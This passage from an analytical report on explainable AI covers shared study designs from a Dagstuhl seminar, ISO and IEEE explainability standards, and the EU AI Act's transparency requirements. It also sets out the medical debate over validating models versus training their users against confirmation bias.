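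In the results on model organisms, changing how researchers planted a behaviour could cut a tool's success rate from 41% to 16%. A single error rate on the screen would therefore look more certain than it is, so the interface would have to show which kinds of planted fault the figure came from.

### Shared designs and technical standards

Researchers could agree on how to run studies before they agree on what counts as a good explanation. That was the aim of the Dagstuhl seminar, where 20 researchers met for four days in spring 2025. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports that the participants produced a list of criteria with definitions, advice on which criteria suit which purpose, and three outline studies that other teams could reuse. One participant, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 proposed properties of explainable systems across 160 publications, so a shorter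 shared list would be progress.

In the most detailed outline, nurses must each choose one patient for a single intensive care bed. They first choose alone, then see an AI's ranking of the patients. Some also see one of two kinds of explanation. The AI is right 80% of the time. The researcher records whether nurses end up choosing the right patient and how far they moved towards the AI's advice, and can add a prediction task at the end.

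This design has the comparison group that many studies lack, and it records the nurse's first choice. But it counts any nurse who ends up agreeing with a wrong ranking as over-reliant. Some of these nurses may have first picked the right patient and then deferred to the AI, which is over-reliance in the ordinary sense. Others may have picked the same wrong patient as the AI from the start, which is where confirmation bias could operate. A researcher could separate the two groups by sorting the existing results by first choice.

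The other outlines are weaker on this point. The study of a hiring system relies mainly on a questionnaire about whether the AI seems fair and its explanations seem useful, although it also lists actual understanding as a measure. The seminar's criteria for auditing include the auditor's own trust in the system, which makes little sense as a goal if the system is bad. Stumpf and colleagues say researchers should check an explanation's fidelity before testing it on people, but they acknowledge that definitions of fidelity differ and are still difficult to apply. The shared designs therefore start after a fidelity check that has no agreed measure.

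ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from 2025, describes approaches that developers can use to meet different groups' needs for explanation. IEEE 2894, published in 2024, covers types of explanation method, where to use them and how to evaluate them. It is a guide, which in the IEEE's terms means that it offers suggestions and sets no mandatory requirements. IEEE 7001, from 2021, defines levels of transparency that an assessor can test. At one level, for instance, a user must be able to ask the system why it has just done something. An assessor can easily confirm that this function exists, but that does not establish whether its answers are faithful.

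### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets several requirements that explanations could help meet, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring and lending. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough that the organizations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people overseeing a system can interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

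None of these articles sets a measure of explanation quality, although Article 15 of the Act requires developers to declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in its instructions. The supplier of a bank's credit model must therefore state how often the model is right, but does not have to state how often its explanations are right. Article 14 names over-reliance as a danger but does not mention confirmation bias.

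The design duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The delay gives standards bodies time to agree on a measure of explanation quality, but the amendment does not require them to.

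### Validate the model, or train its users?

Some medical researchers would stop relying on explanations of a model's output for individual patients. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to build justified trust or reveal bias in individual cases. They want developers to test models rigorously on data from the original hospital and others, and they warn regulators against requiring explanations. In the same year, Boris Babic and colleagues similarly thought the benefits of explainability in healthcare "are not what they appear", Pearson reports in the trade publication HealthExec.

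The case for validation is strong because a model's predictions can be checked against patients' diagnoses, while explanations have no ground truth. But an overall score can hide a serious fault. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, and a model that detects drains flags only those 80. It finds 80% of cases, and would find about 80% at any other hospital where a similar share of these patients have drains. Only a separate test on patients without drains exposes the problem, and someone has to think of running it, perhaps after seeing an odd heatmap.

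Cinà, Röber and colleagues wrote *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022, revised 2025) in reply to Ghassemi and other critics. They accept that explanations can be wrong, that users are prone to confirmation bias and that there is no objective measure of explainability, but argue that these problems are no reason to give up on explainable AI. They think thorough validation should be standard for every model, and that explanations can add to it, for example by helping developers discard implausible models before an expensive trial.

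Developers who discard models because the explanations look implausible, as in that example, will throw out some sound models and keep some flawed ones. Cinà, Röber and colleagues made more modest claims in the 2025 version of *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* than in the 2022 version. In 2022 they called explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control" and wrote that explanation methods lead developers to discard the vast majority of models before testing. In 2025 they called it "a useful tool" and wrote only that developers may discard models in this way.

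The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. In her 2020 talk, Ghassemi favoured using explanations to audit models for flaws and bias, and Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace validation. They disagree about whether a doctor should see an explanation for an individual patient. Cinà and colleagues think the objection applies mostly to images, where nobody can tell whether the model recognizes the same shape as the doctor. In a patient's record, a feature such as blood glucose has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason. The distinction is fair, but a clear meaning doesn't prevent a biased reading. The employment counsellors and property experts in earlier experiments saw features with obvious meanings, yet they were still influenced more by explanations that agreed with their own views.

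Cinà and colleagues prefer training as the remedy for confirmation bias. They point out that many researchers misunderstand p-values, but nobody considers this a good reason to abandon significance tests. European rules already regulate training for users of medical devices. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* similarly argues that clinicians who understand the danger of mistaking the model's reasons for causes in the world can decide for themselves how useful explanations are.

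Training could well teach that distinction, and Ha and Kim's result on advance information gives this some support. But the comparison with p-values is less helpful than it looks, because a significance test has a stated error rate and most heatmaps don't. If there is no real effect and the test's assumptions hold, a 5% threshold gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A teacher can explain that number and correct a student who misreads it. Without such a number, a course on heatmaps can warn doctors that explanations are sometimes wrong, but it can't tell them how much to discount the one on the screen.
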